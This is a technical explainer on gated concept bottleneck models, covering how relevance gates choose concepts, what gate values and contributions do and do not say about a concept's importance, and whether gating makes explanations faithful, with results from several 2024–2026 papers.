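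With β at 0.0001, a gate with a probability of 0.9 adds only 0.0008 nats to the loss. If all 211 concepts in the bird vocabulary had that probability, their gates would add 0.17 nats per photograph, about as much as the cross-entropy falls when the probability of the correct species rises from 0.80 to 0.95. A concept that helps to distinguish the species lowers the cross-entropy by much more than its gate's penalty, while one that does nothing adds slightly to the loss on every photograph.

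A random draw of 0 or 1 has no gradient either, so during training the model uses the hard concrete gate's sampling step without the stretch and clip. At test time it draws an exact 0 or 1.

### Fewer concepts, higher accuracy

On the bird photographs, gating made the model more accurate. The table gives results for two versions of CLIP's image network.

| CUB | Accuracy without gates | Accuracy with gates | Concepts kept per image, of 211 |
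|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.7% | 72.3% | 21% (about 45) |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.1% | 79.5% | 13% (about 28) |

On ImageNet, the ViT-B/16 model's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 79.3% with 7% of its concepts open. That still leaves more than 300 of the 4,505 concepts open, too many for a person to read. On Places365, a collection of scene photographs, accuracy fell from 54.4% to 52.6%.

A charge for using concepts would normally lower accuracy a little, so the improvement needs an explanation. One possibility is that the gates remove misleading scores. CLIP's similarities are unreliable for fine details of birds, and Panousis and colleagues point out that a gate can remove an unrelated concept to which CLIP has given a high score. (It can't do the reverse, because a concept with a score of zero contributes nothing even with its gate open.)

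The gates add parameters that take the image embedding directly as input. The ViT-B/16 embedding has 512 numbers, so 211 gates need about 108,000 weights, compared with about 42,000 in the head. Without gates, the head receives only the 211 similarities. With gates, any information in the embedding can affect the prediction by changing which gates open, so part of the accuracy gain may come from the gate pattern itself.

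Two results from a follow-up paper, *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* (Panousis, Ienco and Marcos, 2024), fit this second explanation. A linear classifier trained on the full ViT-B/16 embedding, without concepts, reached 81.9% accuracy on the birds, so the embedding contains information about the species that the 211 concept scores don't pass on. With the 200 species names as the vocabulary, the head reached 80.3% without gates and 78.9% with them. The gates no longer helped when the scores carried most of the useful information.

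### Gates on two levels

The model in the follow-up paper is designed to find small details that can be missed when each concept is compared with the whole image. It uses one vocabulary of high-level concepts, which are class names such as bird species, and another of low-level concepts, which are attributes such as wing colour. The model compares the whole image with the class names, cuts the image into 16 patches, and compares each patch with the attributes.

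Bernoulli gates control class names at the image level and attributes at the patch level. An attribute can be open in a patch only if its own gate is open there and at least one class with that attribute is open for the whole image. If the gates for all black-winged species are closed, "black wings" is closed in every patch. The loss is the sum of a cross-entropy for each level and a divergence for every gate, so errors at the patch level can also change which class names are open.

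On CUB, a patch-level model without gates classified 39.1% of the birds correctly. Adding gates raised accuracy to 59.6% with 58% of the attributes open, and linking the gates to the class names raised it to 73.2% with 30% open. Part of the second gain probably comes from the class names, because the set of open class names already narrows down the answer before the model considers any patch. The share of class names left open also rose, from 19% in the single-level model to 50% in the linked one.

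The open attributes matched human labels better than those of a single-level model, but still poorly. Panousis and colleagues measured the overlap by dividing the number of attributes that were both open and labelled as present in a photograph by the number that were open, labelled or both. The overlap was 17.6%, compared with 9.5% for the single-level model.

Random starting points and random gates could make the results unstable, but across ten training runs of the two-level model, accuracy varied by only about 0.2 percentage points and the share of open gates by 1.0 to 1.4 points. The runs therefore used about the same number of concepts, though they may not have chosen the same ones.

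### Settings that change the list

The penalty for an open gate, β, is the most obvious setting to adjust, but its effect isn't always predictable. In tests of the single-level model on the bird dataset, with the prior at 0.001, raising β from 0.0001 to 0.0005 cut the share of open concepts from 37.7% to 20.9% and lowered accuracy from 82.2% to 81.4%. With the prior at 0.0001, reducing β to a tenth of its value lowered the share from 16.1% to 14.1%, even though a smaller penalty should open more gates. The number of open concepts evidently also depends on other parts of the training process.

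Temperature determines how closely the random gates in training resemble on/off switches. Suppose a gate is equally likely to be open or closed. At a temperature of 0.1, the setting in both the single-level and the two-level model, only about 11% of its sampled values lie between 0.1 and 0.9, before any stretching. At 2/3, the setting in *DPMA* (2026), a method for compressing large neural networks, about 62% do. A low temperature trains the head on gates close to the hard ones used at test time, but most samples then give almost no gradient because the gate is already near 0 or 1.

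The starting value of a matters too. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025), which uses hard concrete gates to choose terms for a formula, treats it as a kind of prior, with terms that start at −1 less likely to survive than those that start at 0. The paper also suggests stopping training when most gates have a probability below 0.01 or above 0.99.

After training, the designer has to turn the gate probabilities into a list of active concepts. Sampling each gate from its probability can give the same photograph a different explanation every time. The two-level model instead opens every gate whose probability is above 0.05. This makes the explanation repeatable, but a concept with a probability of 0.06, which was off in most training draws, now counts in full.

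Panousis and Marcos deal with this mismatch by training the model in two stages. They first train the gates and the head together for 1,500 passes through the data. They then freeze the gates, apply a threshold, and retrain only the head for another 200 passes, so that its weights fit the concepts that remain after thresholding. They repeat the second stage for a range of thresholds and choose one using validation data. In their comparison, the L1, hard concrete and Bernoulli gates reached similar accuracy when they kept similar numbers of concepts, but differed in how many of those concepts were present in the image.

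A prediction that uses only a few concepts can still be fragile if it depends almost entirely on one of them. Dropout switches off concepts at random during training, so the head learns not to depend on any one concept. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) trains several heads on the same concepts and gives each head its own random selection, so that no head can rely on a single shortcut.

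*AnyBottle* uses nested dropout, an ordered form of dropout. It keeps the concepts in the order it selected them and, at each training step, switches off every concept after a random position. The head therefore learns to predict from the first five concepts, the first twenty or all of them. At test time the model can add concepts one by one and stop once its confidence is high enough, so it uses fewer concepts for easy images without a separate gate network.

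Random dropout and a penalty on open gates have opposite effects. If dropout may remove "black wings" at any training step, the head predicts better when it also gives weight to "black back" and "black tail", but the penalty increases with each open gate and so favours keeping only one of the three.

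## What does a gate value say about a concept's importance?

A gate is only one of the three factors in a concept's contribution, and the prediction depends on their product, so the gate value alone doesn't measure the concept's importance. A gate can be small, say 0.05, because the concept's weight is large, because another concept carries the same information, or because the concept is absent from the input.

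### Trading gate for weight

In the toy toxicity classifier, insult has a score of 0.9, a weight of 2.0 and a gate of 0.95, so it contributes 1.71 to the logit. If the gate were ten times smaller for every comment and the weight ten times larger, the contribution would still be 20 × 0.095 × 0.9 = 1.71, and the probability of "toxic" would still be 0.60. But an explanation that omits concepts with gates below 0.1 would then leave out insult and list profanity (0.40) and threat (0.10).

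If only the gates are penalized, this change lowers the penalty, because the sum of the four gates falls from 1.50 to 0.645. A simple logistic gate can't make the change exactly, because dividing its value by ten requires subtracting 5.2 from its input a when the gate is 0.95, but only about 2.3 when the gate is already small. A more flexible gate network can come close.

Hu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *SWIM*, describe the same loophole in a model for simulated robots. They learn one global gate for each feature of a scene, such as a cube's position, by training a network to predict the robot's actions from gated changes in those features. They conclude from the loophole that only the relative sizes of the gates matter. But the loophole also applies to each feature separately, so the predictions don't determine the relative sizes either.

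In their experiments, the gate values depended heavily on the penalty. When they raised it from 0.01 to 0.10 in a task with two cubes, the gate on one cube's y-coordinate fell from 0.94 to 0.51, and the feature dropped from joint first place to fourth. Across four training objectives in a task with one cube, the number of gates at 0.5 or above ranged from 0 to 20 out of 22, but the robot's success rate stayed between 75.5% and 77.0%. Matching coordinates of different cubes usually got almost the same value, so the gates weren't arbitrary, though the similarity is probably due in part to all the gates starting at 0.88 and training together.

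### Penalties on weights, and hard gates

Penalising the weights as well makes the trade expensive. Kolb, Frost and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating*, worked out what happens when a weight w and a fixed gate g both carry a squared penalty:

λ/2 · (w² + g²)

For a given product w · g, this penalty is lowest when the two factors are equal in magnitude, where it equals λ times the absolute value of the product. The pair of squared penalties therefore acts like an L1 penalty on the product. In the toy classifier, profanity has a weight of 0.5 and a gate of 0.40, so the product is 0.20. Leaving out λ, the penalty is 0.205, and its minimum for that product is 0.20, when both factors are about 0.447. If the gate shrinks to 0.04 and the weight grows to 5, the product is still 0.20 but the penalty rises to 12.5.

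Kolb and colleagues also showed that without a penalty, the difference between w² and g² stays constant during training, at least in the limit of very small training steps. The split between gate and weight then depends on their random starting values.

Even with both penalties, a gate has no absolute scale, because the best split between gate and weight depends on how strong the designer makes each penalty. Suppose the insult gate has the same value for every comment and carries an L1 penalty, while the weight carries a squared one. If the weight penalty is a hundredth as strong as the gate penalty, a gate of 0.42 and a weight of 4.6 give a product of 1.9 with the smallest total penalty. If it is a thousandth as strong, the best gate for the same product is 0.19, even though insult is equally important in both cases.

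A weight penalty can also close gates by itself. Sparse networks with random gates often penalize a weight only when its gate is open, so training can avoid the penalty by closing the gate. *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (2022) describes a case of this in image classifiers, where training removed far more of the network than the designers had specified. Blocking the weight penalty's gradient from reaching the gates fixed the problem.

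Hard gates rule out the trade altogether, since a gate of 1 can't become 0.1. They also avoid a side effect of penalties on size, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for analysing neural networks, calls shrinkage: a feature can get a low value even when it is clearly present. The review describes a remedy from sparse autoencoders, networks that break another model's activations into many rarely active features. A gated sparse autoencoder computes

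feature value = 1[gate input > 0] · max(0, size input)

where the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. One part of the network decides whether the feature is on, and another decides how large it is. A hard relevance gate works in a similar way, so it shows whether a concept gets through but not how much it affects the prediction.

The full contribution, w · g · c, is safer to report because it is 1.71 however the model divides it between gate and weight. With several classes, it still needs to be compared between classes. Adding 1 to the weight of "black wings" for every bird species raises all the logits equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged, but it makes black wings look more important for every species. The difference between a concept's contributions to the top two species stays the same.

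### When another concept can take its place

Suppose a bird classifier scores both "red breast" and "red chest" at 0.9, with a weight of 2.0 for each. Gates of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0.5 and 0.5 all add 1.8 to the logit. An L1 penalty on the gates is the same for all three, while a penalty on the number of open gates is lower when only one is open. Which gate stays open may depend on the starting values or on small differences in the scores. If the gate on "red chest" closes, the model can still use "red breast" in its place, so the closed gate doesn't mean that the colour of the bird's chest is irrelevant.

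Contributions have this problem too. A squared penalty on the weights favours splitting a weight between two concepts, because the squares of two weights of 1 sum to 2, while the square of one weight of 2 is 4. Each concept then contributes 0.9 and looks half as important as it would alone.

Some methods for choosing a vocabulary are designed to avoid duplicates. At each step, *AnyBottle* fits the chosen concepts to the outputs of a black-box model and scores each candidate by how well it matches the remaining error. An exact copy of a chosen concept scores zero, however useful the original is.

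Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a formula that separates usefulness from overlap. They rank the vocabulary before training by repeatedly adding the concept with the highest value of

I(c_i; y) − (1/|S|) · Σ_{j in S} I(c_i; c_j)

where y is the class, S is the set of concepts already chosen, and I is mutual information, the average number of bits that one variable reveals about another. The first term is relevance and the second is redundancy. Suppose "red breast" comes first, "red chest" has a relevance of 0.49 bits and "beak shape" has 0.30. If they share 0.45 and 0.05 bits with "red breast", their values are 0.04 and 0.25, so beak shape comes next.

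Because the formula averages redundancy over the concepts in S, a duplicate's value can rise again as S grows. Once S contains "red breast" and nine concepts that each share 0.05 bits with "red chest", the average redundancy of "red chest" is only 0.09 and its value is back up to 0.40.

The ranking is meant to order the dataset's concepts so that a short list from the top gives as much information about the label as possible. On CUB, the first 32 concepts gave 71.8% accuracy, compared with 73.2% for all 112. The ranking is based on labels rather than the trained model, so it doesn't measure which concepts the model relies on. However, it closely matched a ranking by the weights of the full head, with a rank correlation of 0.934.

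Sui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReCBM*, measure importance inside a trained model. Their classifier first predicts each concept directly and then adjusts the prediction using related concepts, for example ones that usually occur together. The importance of concept i is

mean |∂ℓ_y/∂p_i| × mean a_i

where ℓ_y is the logit of the true class, p_i is the adjusted concept score, and both means run over the validation images. The first factor is sensitivity, or how much the logit responds to a small change in the score. The second is the average of what they call the anchor gate, which simplifies to

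a_i = (1 − u_i) / (1 + m_i)

where u_i is the model's uncertainty about the concept and m_i is the amount of evidence from related concepts. The anchor gate sets how much of the direct prediction survives the adjustment. With an uncertainty of 0.1, it is 0.18 for a concept with plenty of related evidence (m = 4) and 0.72 for one with little (m = 0.25). If the logit is equally sensitive to both, the second concept is four times as important.

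This product instead identifies concepts that affect the prediction and would be hard to reconstruct from the others. Two nearly identical concepts can both score low because each helps to reconstruct the other. Chen and colleagues' ranking would normally place one of them early and the other lower. An anchor gate can also be low because the model is unsure about the concept, even if no other concepts could replace it.

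### When absence decides the case

If an absent concept scores 0, it contributes 0 whatever its gate and weight. Suppose the toxicity classifier also has a concept for comments that quote someone else, with a weight of −2.0. "Speaking as a Catholic, you are a bloody idiot" quotes nobody, so the concept contributes nothing and doesn't appear in the explanation. If the comment were a quotation and the gate were fully open, the logit would fall from 0.41 to −1.59 and the probability of "toxic" from 0.60 to 0.17, so the classifier calls the comment toxic partly because it isn't a quotation.

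The designer could instead use the opposite concept, "not a quotation", give it a weight of +2.0 and lower the bias by 2. With the gate fixed at 1, every prediction stays the same, but the new concept contributes 2.0 and overtakes insult at the top of the list. A contribution therefore depends on which state of the concept counts as zero.

A gate value is hard to interpret when the concept is absent. If a concept scores 0 on an input, the label loss gives its gate no gradient there, so only the penalty affects the gate, and it pushes the gate shut. We would therefore expect a closed gate even if the concept's absence were decisive.

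Ordinary image classifiers use the absence of features as well as their presence. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, took the 100 images that most strongly activated each of a network's final-layer units and pasted a small patch into a corner of each image. In VGG19, an older image classifier, a random patch lowered the average activation from 2.98 to 2.68, while a patch from the images that activated the unit least lowered it to 0.94. Many units seem to respond both to the features of one class and to the absence of features from similar classes, such as another breed of dog.

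They also trained a skin-lesion classifier on images in which every benign lesion had a colourful patch beside it and no malignant one did. A standard correction penalised the model for using the patch as evidence that a lesion was benign. When they added patches to malignant lesions, the corrected model classified only 17% of them correctly, apparently because it still treated a missing patch as a sign of cancer. Also penalising the patch's effect on the "malignant" output raised this accuracy to 43%. Standard explanations of malignant images couldn't reveal the shortcut, because those images had no patch to highlight.

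Sui and colleagues found sets of concepts sufficient for recognising single species, and these support the same conclusion. The set for the cardinal includes "blue forehead" and "yellow underparts", neither of which a cardinal has.

A concept's absence can count as evidence if the scores are centred so that zero means average. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) does this in a model called Mechanistic CBM, which subtracts each concept's mean score, divides by its standard deviation, and displays concepts with negative scores as "NOT concept". If a yes-or-no concept occurs in 90% of images, its centred score is about 0.33 when present and −3 when absent, so its absence can contribute nine times as much as its presence. A multiplicative gate can then scale evidence from absence like any other evidence.

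### Rare but decisive concepts

Averaging contributions over a dataset can mislead, even when each contribution is accurate. Suppose 1% of comments contain a threat, and the threat concept has a score of 0.95 and a gate of 1 on those comments and a gate of 0 on the rest. Its average gate is 0.01. A concept whose gate is always 0.05 looks five times as important, even if it never changes a decision.

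A concept's average contribution can understate how much a rare concept matters when it occurs. Threat, with its weight of 3.0, adds 2.85 to the logit when it occurs, which raises the probability of "toxic" from 0.18 to 0.79 in an otherwise harmless comment. Averaged over all comments, it adds only 0.029. If 30% of comments contain profanity that adds 0.16 each time, profanity averages 0.048 and ranks higher, although adding 0.16 to the logit of the same harmless comment raises the probability only from 0.18 to 0.21. It is more informative to report how often a concept's gate is open and how much the concept contributes when it is.

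Several importance measures also undervalue rare concepts. In Chen and colleagues' formula, a concept's relevance can't exceed the uncertainty about that concept. A mark found on only one of 200 equally common species has a relevance of at most 0.045 bits, even if it identifies that species perfectly. A concept found in half of all images can reach 1 bit.

Sui and colleagues average a concept's sensitivity and its anchor gate separately over images, then multiply the two averages, which can hide a rare concept even more. If a concept has a sensitivity of 5 and an anchor gate of 1 on 1% of images, and both are 0 elsewhere, the product of the averages is 0.0005. Multiplying the two values for each image before averaging would give 0.05, which is a hundred times larger.

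*AnyBottle* discards concepts that occur in too few of the examples it examines and ranks the rest by average strength times log(1 + n), where n is the number of examples in which the concept occurs. A concept found in one example would need to be almost six times as strong as one found in 50 to rank equally. This favours broadly useful concepts, but the method draws its candidates from the inputs with the largest errors, which gives rare cases a better chance than a random sample would.

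### How many concepts a decision needs

De Santis, Tong and colleagues count concepts for each decision instead of ranking them over the dataset. For image i and class r, the size of concept k's contribution is

u_k = |concept score × weight|

Their number of contributing concepts (NCC) is the smallest number of concepts whose u values add up to at least a share τ of the total, averaged over images and classes. They set τ to 0.95. Schrodi and colleagues count the concepts that account for 95% of a prediction in the same way, but only for the predicted class.

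Two concepts are enough for the toy comment when contributions are gated, but all four are needed without gates. With gates, insult covers 89.5% of the total contribution, and adding profanity brings the share to 98%. Dividing a concept's gate by ten and multiplying its weight by ten doesn't change the number of concepts needed.

An earlier measure counted the nonzero weights for each class. If a model has a single toxicity output, a limit of five nonzero weights would leave it only five concepts for all comments. NCC allows a large vocabulary as long as each decision uses only a few concepts. At an NCC of 5, Mechanistic CBM classified 73.7% of the CUB birds correctly, compared with 76.7% for the network it was derived from.

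The remaining 5% can still change the answer. If the absolute contributions to a logit total 20 and the top two classes are 0.5 apart, the omitted concepts can add up to 1.0. A low NCC also doesn't show that the concepts mean what their names suggest. De Santis, Tong and colleagues found that one earlier type of model nearly matched an ordinary network on CUB at an NCC of about 1.5, even with random words as its concepts.

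| Number | Question it answers | Applies to | What a near-copy of the concept can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate value | How much does the model scale this score before weighting it? | One input | Close the gate |
| Contribution | How much of this logit comes through the concept? | One input | Take over some or all of it |
| Relevance minus redundancy (Chen and colleagues) | Which concept adds most to those already chosen? | Dataset | Push the later one down the ranking |
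| Sensitivity times irreplaceability (Sui and colleagues) | Which concepts affect the prediction and are hard to reconstruct? | Dataset | Lower the importance of both |
| NCC (De Santis, Tong and colleagues) | How many concepts make up most of a decision? | One decision, then averaged | Raise the count |

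## Does gating make explanations more faithful?

Gating makes explanations shorter, and a gate of exactly zero guarantees that the concept's score is left out of the head's calculation. There is much less evidence that gating makes concept scores measure the concepts they are named after, so a gated explanation can describe that calculation correctly and still give the wrong reason for a prediction.

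### What faithfulness requires

An explanation is faithful if it reports what the prediction depends on. Faithfulness is separate from whether annotators agree that the listed concepts are present or whether users trust the list. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) require that a concept bottleneck detect each concept correctly and that each score represent only its own concept.

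A classifier was trained to sort news articles with photographs into sports, music, food and technology. Early in training, the score for "athletic performance" was highest for sports articles, as it should be, but it also differed clearly between food, music and technology articles. Athletic performance has no bearing on which of these three topics an article covers, so the score was leaking information about the label. The differences nearly disappeared later in training, after a penalty on leakage took effect.

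Moreau and colleagues measure this leakage by comparing the model's score c_j with the true concept value t_j:

task leakage = max(0, I(c_j; y) − I(t_j; y)) / H(y)

Here, I is mutual information and H(y) is the uncertainty about the class before seeing anything. With four equally common classes, H(y) is 2 bits. If the true value of "athletic performance" gives 0.8 bits about the class and the model's score gives 1.2, the leakage is 0.2. A similar formula measures how much information two concept scores share beyond the concepts' natural correlation.

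On the news articles, a label-free model had a task leakage of 0.388, compared with 0.027 for a model whose head had learned from the true concept values. Their accuracies were 98.1% and 97.3%, so accuracy gave almost no sign of the difference. (The "true" values came from similarity scores computed by other models, so these figures inherit any mistakes in those scores.)

Correcting concepts by hand tests whether the head relies on what the concepts mean. If it does, replacing predicted scores with true values should improve its predictions. The model trained with the leakage penalty improved steadily as Moreau and colleagues corrected more concepts. A competing model got worse, which suggests that its head had been using information that the corrections removed.

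These conditions concern the whole path from input to label, and faithfulness to the head's arithmetic is a much weaker property. In the toy toxicity classifier, the statement "insult contributed 1.71 to the logit" is exactly true even if the insult score also responds to mentions of religion. Explanations from an ungated linear head are already faithful in this sense, so gating can't make them more faithful to the arithmetic, though it can make the arithmetic easier to read.

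### The case for gating

The argument that gating improves faithfulness has three premises:

1. A gate of exactly zero removes the concept's direct path to the logit.
2. The model computes the gates afresh for each input, so they describe this case and not an average one.
3. Only a few gates are open, so a person can read every term that remains.

If these premises were enough, the list of open concepts would fully explain the prediction. The claim about the direct path is exactly true for hard gates but only roughly true for soft ones. For example, with a weight of 3.0, a score of 0.95 and a soft gate of 0.05, "threat" still adds 0.14 to the logit.

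### What an exact zero guarantees

In *Certified, Not Explained*, Parveen and Zia (2026) tested how far such a guarantee extends. Their model cuts a CT image of a lung nodule into 64 patches, scores six concepts that radiologists rate, such as spiculation (spiky edges), and predicts from those scores whether the nodule is malignant. The gates act on the patches, not on the concepts, but the question is still whether a closed gate means that the prediction doesn't depend on the input it gates.

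The model uses hard concrete gates, which close about two thirds of the patches. Parveen and Zia held the gates fixed, replaced the contents of the closed patches with extreme noise or with air, and measured how much the concept and malignancy logits changed. Across 15 trained models, the largest change was exactly 0.

They got this result only by blocking the right routes through the network. Their network is a selective state-space model, which reads the patches in sequence and updates a running memory, and information from a patch can travel through it by five routes. Gating the step size, which controls how strongly each patch updates the memory, was neither necessary nor sufficient, although researchers usually treat the step size as the selection mechanism. The model instead had to mask the input to a small convolution that mixes neighbouring patches, and keep closed patches out of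 the final average. Without the convolution mask, the malignancy logit moved by as much as 5.0, and the guarantee failed in all 15 models.

The guarantee also assumes that the gates stay fixed. Parveen and Zia tested an earlier version of the model by replacing the closed patches with air in 213 images and letting the model recompute its gates. Every closed gate reopened, and the concept logits changed by 0.445 on average. The contents of those patches had mattered because they had kept the gates closed.

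For a concept gate, the corresponding guarantee is that changing the threat score would not change this logit if the gates stayed fixed. Threat could still have influenced the prediction, because the threat score, or the words behind it, may have helped set the gates.

### Whether the gates describe this case

The patch gates respond to the individual image. When Parveen and Zia shifted the images so that the nodule was off-centre, the open patches moved with it. But a gate can follow the input closely without reflecting the reason for the prediction.

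To check this, they shuffled the concept and malignancy labels and retrained the model, but kept the nodule outlines, which they had also used to train the gates. The new model could no longer diagnose anything, but its gate maps had a correlation of 0.993 with those of the model trained on the correct labels. The correlation was 0.992 between two models trained on the correct labels that differed only in their random starting points. The gates had learned where the nodule was from the outlines, and their maps showed no visible sign of what makes a nodule malignant.

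The model also has a separate set of patch gates for each concept. After Parveen and Zia subtracted the pattern common to all six concepts, the remaining maps had a correlation of only 0.078 even between properly trained models. A map labelled "spiculation" therefore showed almost nothing specific to spiculation. Gates on concepts usually learn from the label loss rather than from outlines, so they might do better on the same test.

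The open patches contained useful evidence. In a further experiment, Parveen and Zia removed 16 of the 64 patches from every image and trained a new classifier on the rest. The table gives the chance that this classifier ranks a malignant nodule above a benign one, so a lower figure means the removed patches held more information.

| Patches removed | Nodule in the centre | Nodule off-centre |
|---|---|---|
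| None | 0.874 | 0.852 |
| Random | 0.827 | 0.823 |
| Highest gate values | 0.721 | 0.666 |
| Highest scores from an attribution method applied after training | 0.702 | 0.643 |
| The central 16 | 0.647 | 0.886 |

Removing the patches with the highest gate values did far more damage than removing random ones. But on centred images, removing the middle of the picture did even more damage. The attribution method was at least as good as the gates in both settings. Parveen and Zia suggest using the gates to limit what the prediction can depend on, and the attribution method to rank the patches within that limit.

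### Whether the short list is complete

A list of open concepts is easy to read, but it explains the prediction only if the listed concepts are enough to produce it. Researchers test this by keeping only the listed concepts and checking whether the prediction stays the same (sufficiency), or by removing them and checking whether it changes (comprehensiveness).

*Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports results for both tests, using a dictionary of concepts that several networks share. Keeping only ten shared concepts gave the same predicted class as the full dictionary in 62–88% of cases, depending on the network. Removing those ten left the predicted class unchanged in 26–48% of cases. The ten concepts therefore mattered, but they were not always enough to reproduce the prediction, and the remaining concepts often reproduced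 it without them.

With a hard gate, closed concepts contribute nothing to the prediction, so keeping only the open ones always passes the sufficiency test if the gates stay fixed. Passing is no longer guaranteed when hundreds of gates are open, as on ImageNet in the experiments of Panousis and colleagues, and the explanation shows only the top few concepts.

### Removing the ten most supportive concepts

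Ranjbar and colleagues ran a comprehensiveness test with a random control on their gated text classifiers. For each input, they ranked every concept at every layer by its contribution to the label. They set the ten most supportive concepts to zero, recomputed the prediction, then repeated this with the same number of concepts chosen at random. If a comment had several emotion labels, they combined the top ten for each label. They zeroed the concepts after the gates had acted, so the test doesn't measure any effect a concept has on other gates.

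On GoEmotions, a collection of short comments with 28 emotion labels, removing the most supportive concepts lowered the label's probability by 0.283 on average, compared with 0.001 for random concepts. In one example, "Lol! But I love your last name though. XD", the probability of "amusement" fell from 0.869 to 0.113. On comments that the toxicity model had correctly flagged as toxic, removing the most supportive concepts lowered the probability by 0.347, compared with 0.003 for random concepts.

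The same pattern appeared in the missing-verb experiment with Qwen. Targeted removal changed the model's top prediction in 36.1% of cases, compared with 3.0% for random removal. But the model's explanations were long, with about 546 of its 768 concepts active.

On GoEmotions, the top ten concepts were again only part of the explanation. Removing five concepts lowered the probability by 0.201, and removing twenty lowered it by 0.353. The second ten, which a top-ten list would leave out, accounted for 0.07 of the 0.353.

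These results show that the head uses the concepts ranked highest, but a linear head would almost certainly pass this test. Once the model has set its layer weights, the logit is a sum of contributions, and the researchers removed the largest positive ones. Concepts chosen at random from the 672 mostly make small contributions, some positive and some negative. In the toy classifier, deleting insult lowers the logit from 0.41 to −1.30 and the probability of "toxic" from 0.60 to 0.21, whether or not the insult score measures insults.

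*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) raises a related objection to interventions inside the model being explained: the intervention and the explanation share the same parameters. Its method regenerates the input instead. For a toxicity classifier, the equivalent would be to rewrite the comment without the insult and see whether the prediction changes.

### Whether the gates caused the drop

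The gap between targeted and random removal, a possible measure of faithfulness, does not consistently favour the full method. Ranjbar and colleagues compared their model with a control that they trained on the label loss alone, without the extra penalties that encourage sparse and distinct concepts. On AG News, a collection of news articles in four topics, the gap was 0.395 for the full model and 0.049 for the control. On GoEmotions, the control had the larger gap.

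| Model | Layers with concepts | Extra penalties | Gap on GoEmotions | Gap on AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 12 | Yes | 0.282 | 0.395 |
| Control | 12 | No | 0.368 | 0.049 |
| Single-layer model | 1 | Yes | 0.395 | – |
| Single-layer control | 1 | No | 0.479 | – |

Ranjbar and colleagues caution against reading a larger gap in the table as a sign of a more faithful explanation. On GoEmotions, the simplest model, with a single layer of concepts and no penalties, has the largest gap. But a single-layer model has far fewer concepts, so deleting ten of them removes a much larger share of what the head receives.

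The small gap for the AG News control probably has a similarly mechanical cause. Its concept scores were strongly correlated, and the ten largest made up only about 10% of the total, compared with 50% in the full model. Deleting ten therefore left many near-copies that supported the same topic. The control's contributions were as exact as the full model's, but no set of ten was decisive.

The gap also depends on how confident the model is. For a yes-or-no label, lowering the logit from 6 to 4 reduces the probability by 0.015, while lowering it from 1 to −1 reduces it by 0.46.

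The controls can't show what the gates do, because they appear to have gates too. Ranjbar and colleagues describe them as the same kind of architecture without the extra penalties, and don't mention removing the gates. They also ran a separate series of tests on GoEmotions in which every model had the same architecture and only the penalties differed:

| Training on GoEmotions | Share of the ten largest concept scores | Gap |
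|---|---|---|
| Label loss only | 6.8% | 0.323 |
| Chosen set of penalties | 13.0% | 0.287 |
| Same, without the penalty on concept scores | 7.6% | 0.324 |
| Same, without the penalty on open gates | 12.7% | 0.281 |

Dropping the penalty on open gates made almost no difference, and the change in the gap was smaller than the variation between training runs. Most of the concentration in the concept scores came from the penalty on their size, which also accounted for the smaller gap. This penalty applies to the scores after gating, so training can reduce it either by closing gates or by shrinking the scores before gating, and the results don't distinguish between the two. Measuring the effect of gating would require a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained with every gate fixed at 1, which the paper doesn't report.

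*FaCT* (2025) gives further reason for caution about deletion tests. It recommends comparing importance measures only on the same concepts in the same layer, because the number of concepts and how importance is spread among them also affect the result. Each of Ranjbar and colleagues' models learns its own concepts, so their comparisons don't meet this standard.

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) rejects deletion tests altogether. Setting a concept to zero may not remove it completely or may disturb other concepts, and it can create combinations of values that never occurred in training. Zero is a particular problem for Ranjbar and colleagues' classifiers because their concept scores can be negative, so a score of zero is a middling value and may not mean that the concept is absent.

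### When the scores don't match their names

A deletion test doesn't show whether a concept's name is accurate. Ranjbar and colleagues had language models audit 300 of their concept names against the text that activated each concept, and the audit fully accepted 65% of them. One rejected concept in the news model was named "Politics" but responded mainly to sports terms such as "points", "knee" and "Champions League". If this concept had a large contribution to a prediction, the explanation could report the size of that contribution correctly but would wrongly attribute it to political content.

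Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied this problem in models that learn a map from a frozen image network's activations to concept scores. They call the map faithful if its scores match the true concepts as closely as possible on images from the actual task. This corresponds to Moreau and colleagues' requirement that the model detect concepts correctly.

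They first replaced the map with random numbers, which made the concepts meaningless. As they added more random concepts, accuracy approached that of the original network. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, models with real concepts did only slightly better than models with random maps of the same size. This happens because random scores can preserve the original activations. If the activations vary in only 50 independent directions, 50 random linear scores are generally enough to reconstruct them, and a linear head can classify as if there were no bottleneck.

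For a more direct test, they used computer-drawn images of single objects, such as a red striped square, whose true concepts they knew. They compared two heads for each model. One learned from the model's own concept scores, and the other applied the correct rule for turning true concepts into one of 36 classes.

| How the model learned its concepts | Concept accuracy | Accuracy with a trained head | Accuracy with the correct rule |
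|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, images from the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, visually different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Labels from an object detector | 85% | 100% | 4% |

Random guessing would score about 3%. The trained heads were nearly perfect in every case because they had adapted to whatever the scores contained, which hid the failures. Schmalwasser and colleagues found that the object detector had trouble recognising concepts in these artificial images, despite its concept accuracy of 85%. Most concepts are absent from any one image, so a model that rarely finds any can still be right most of the time.

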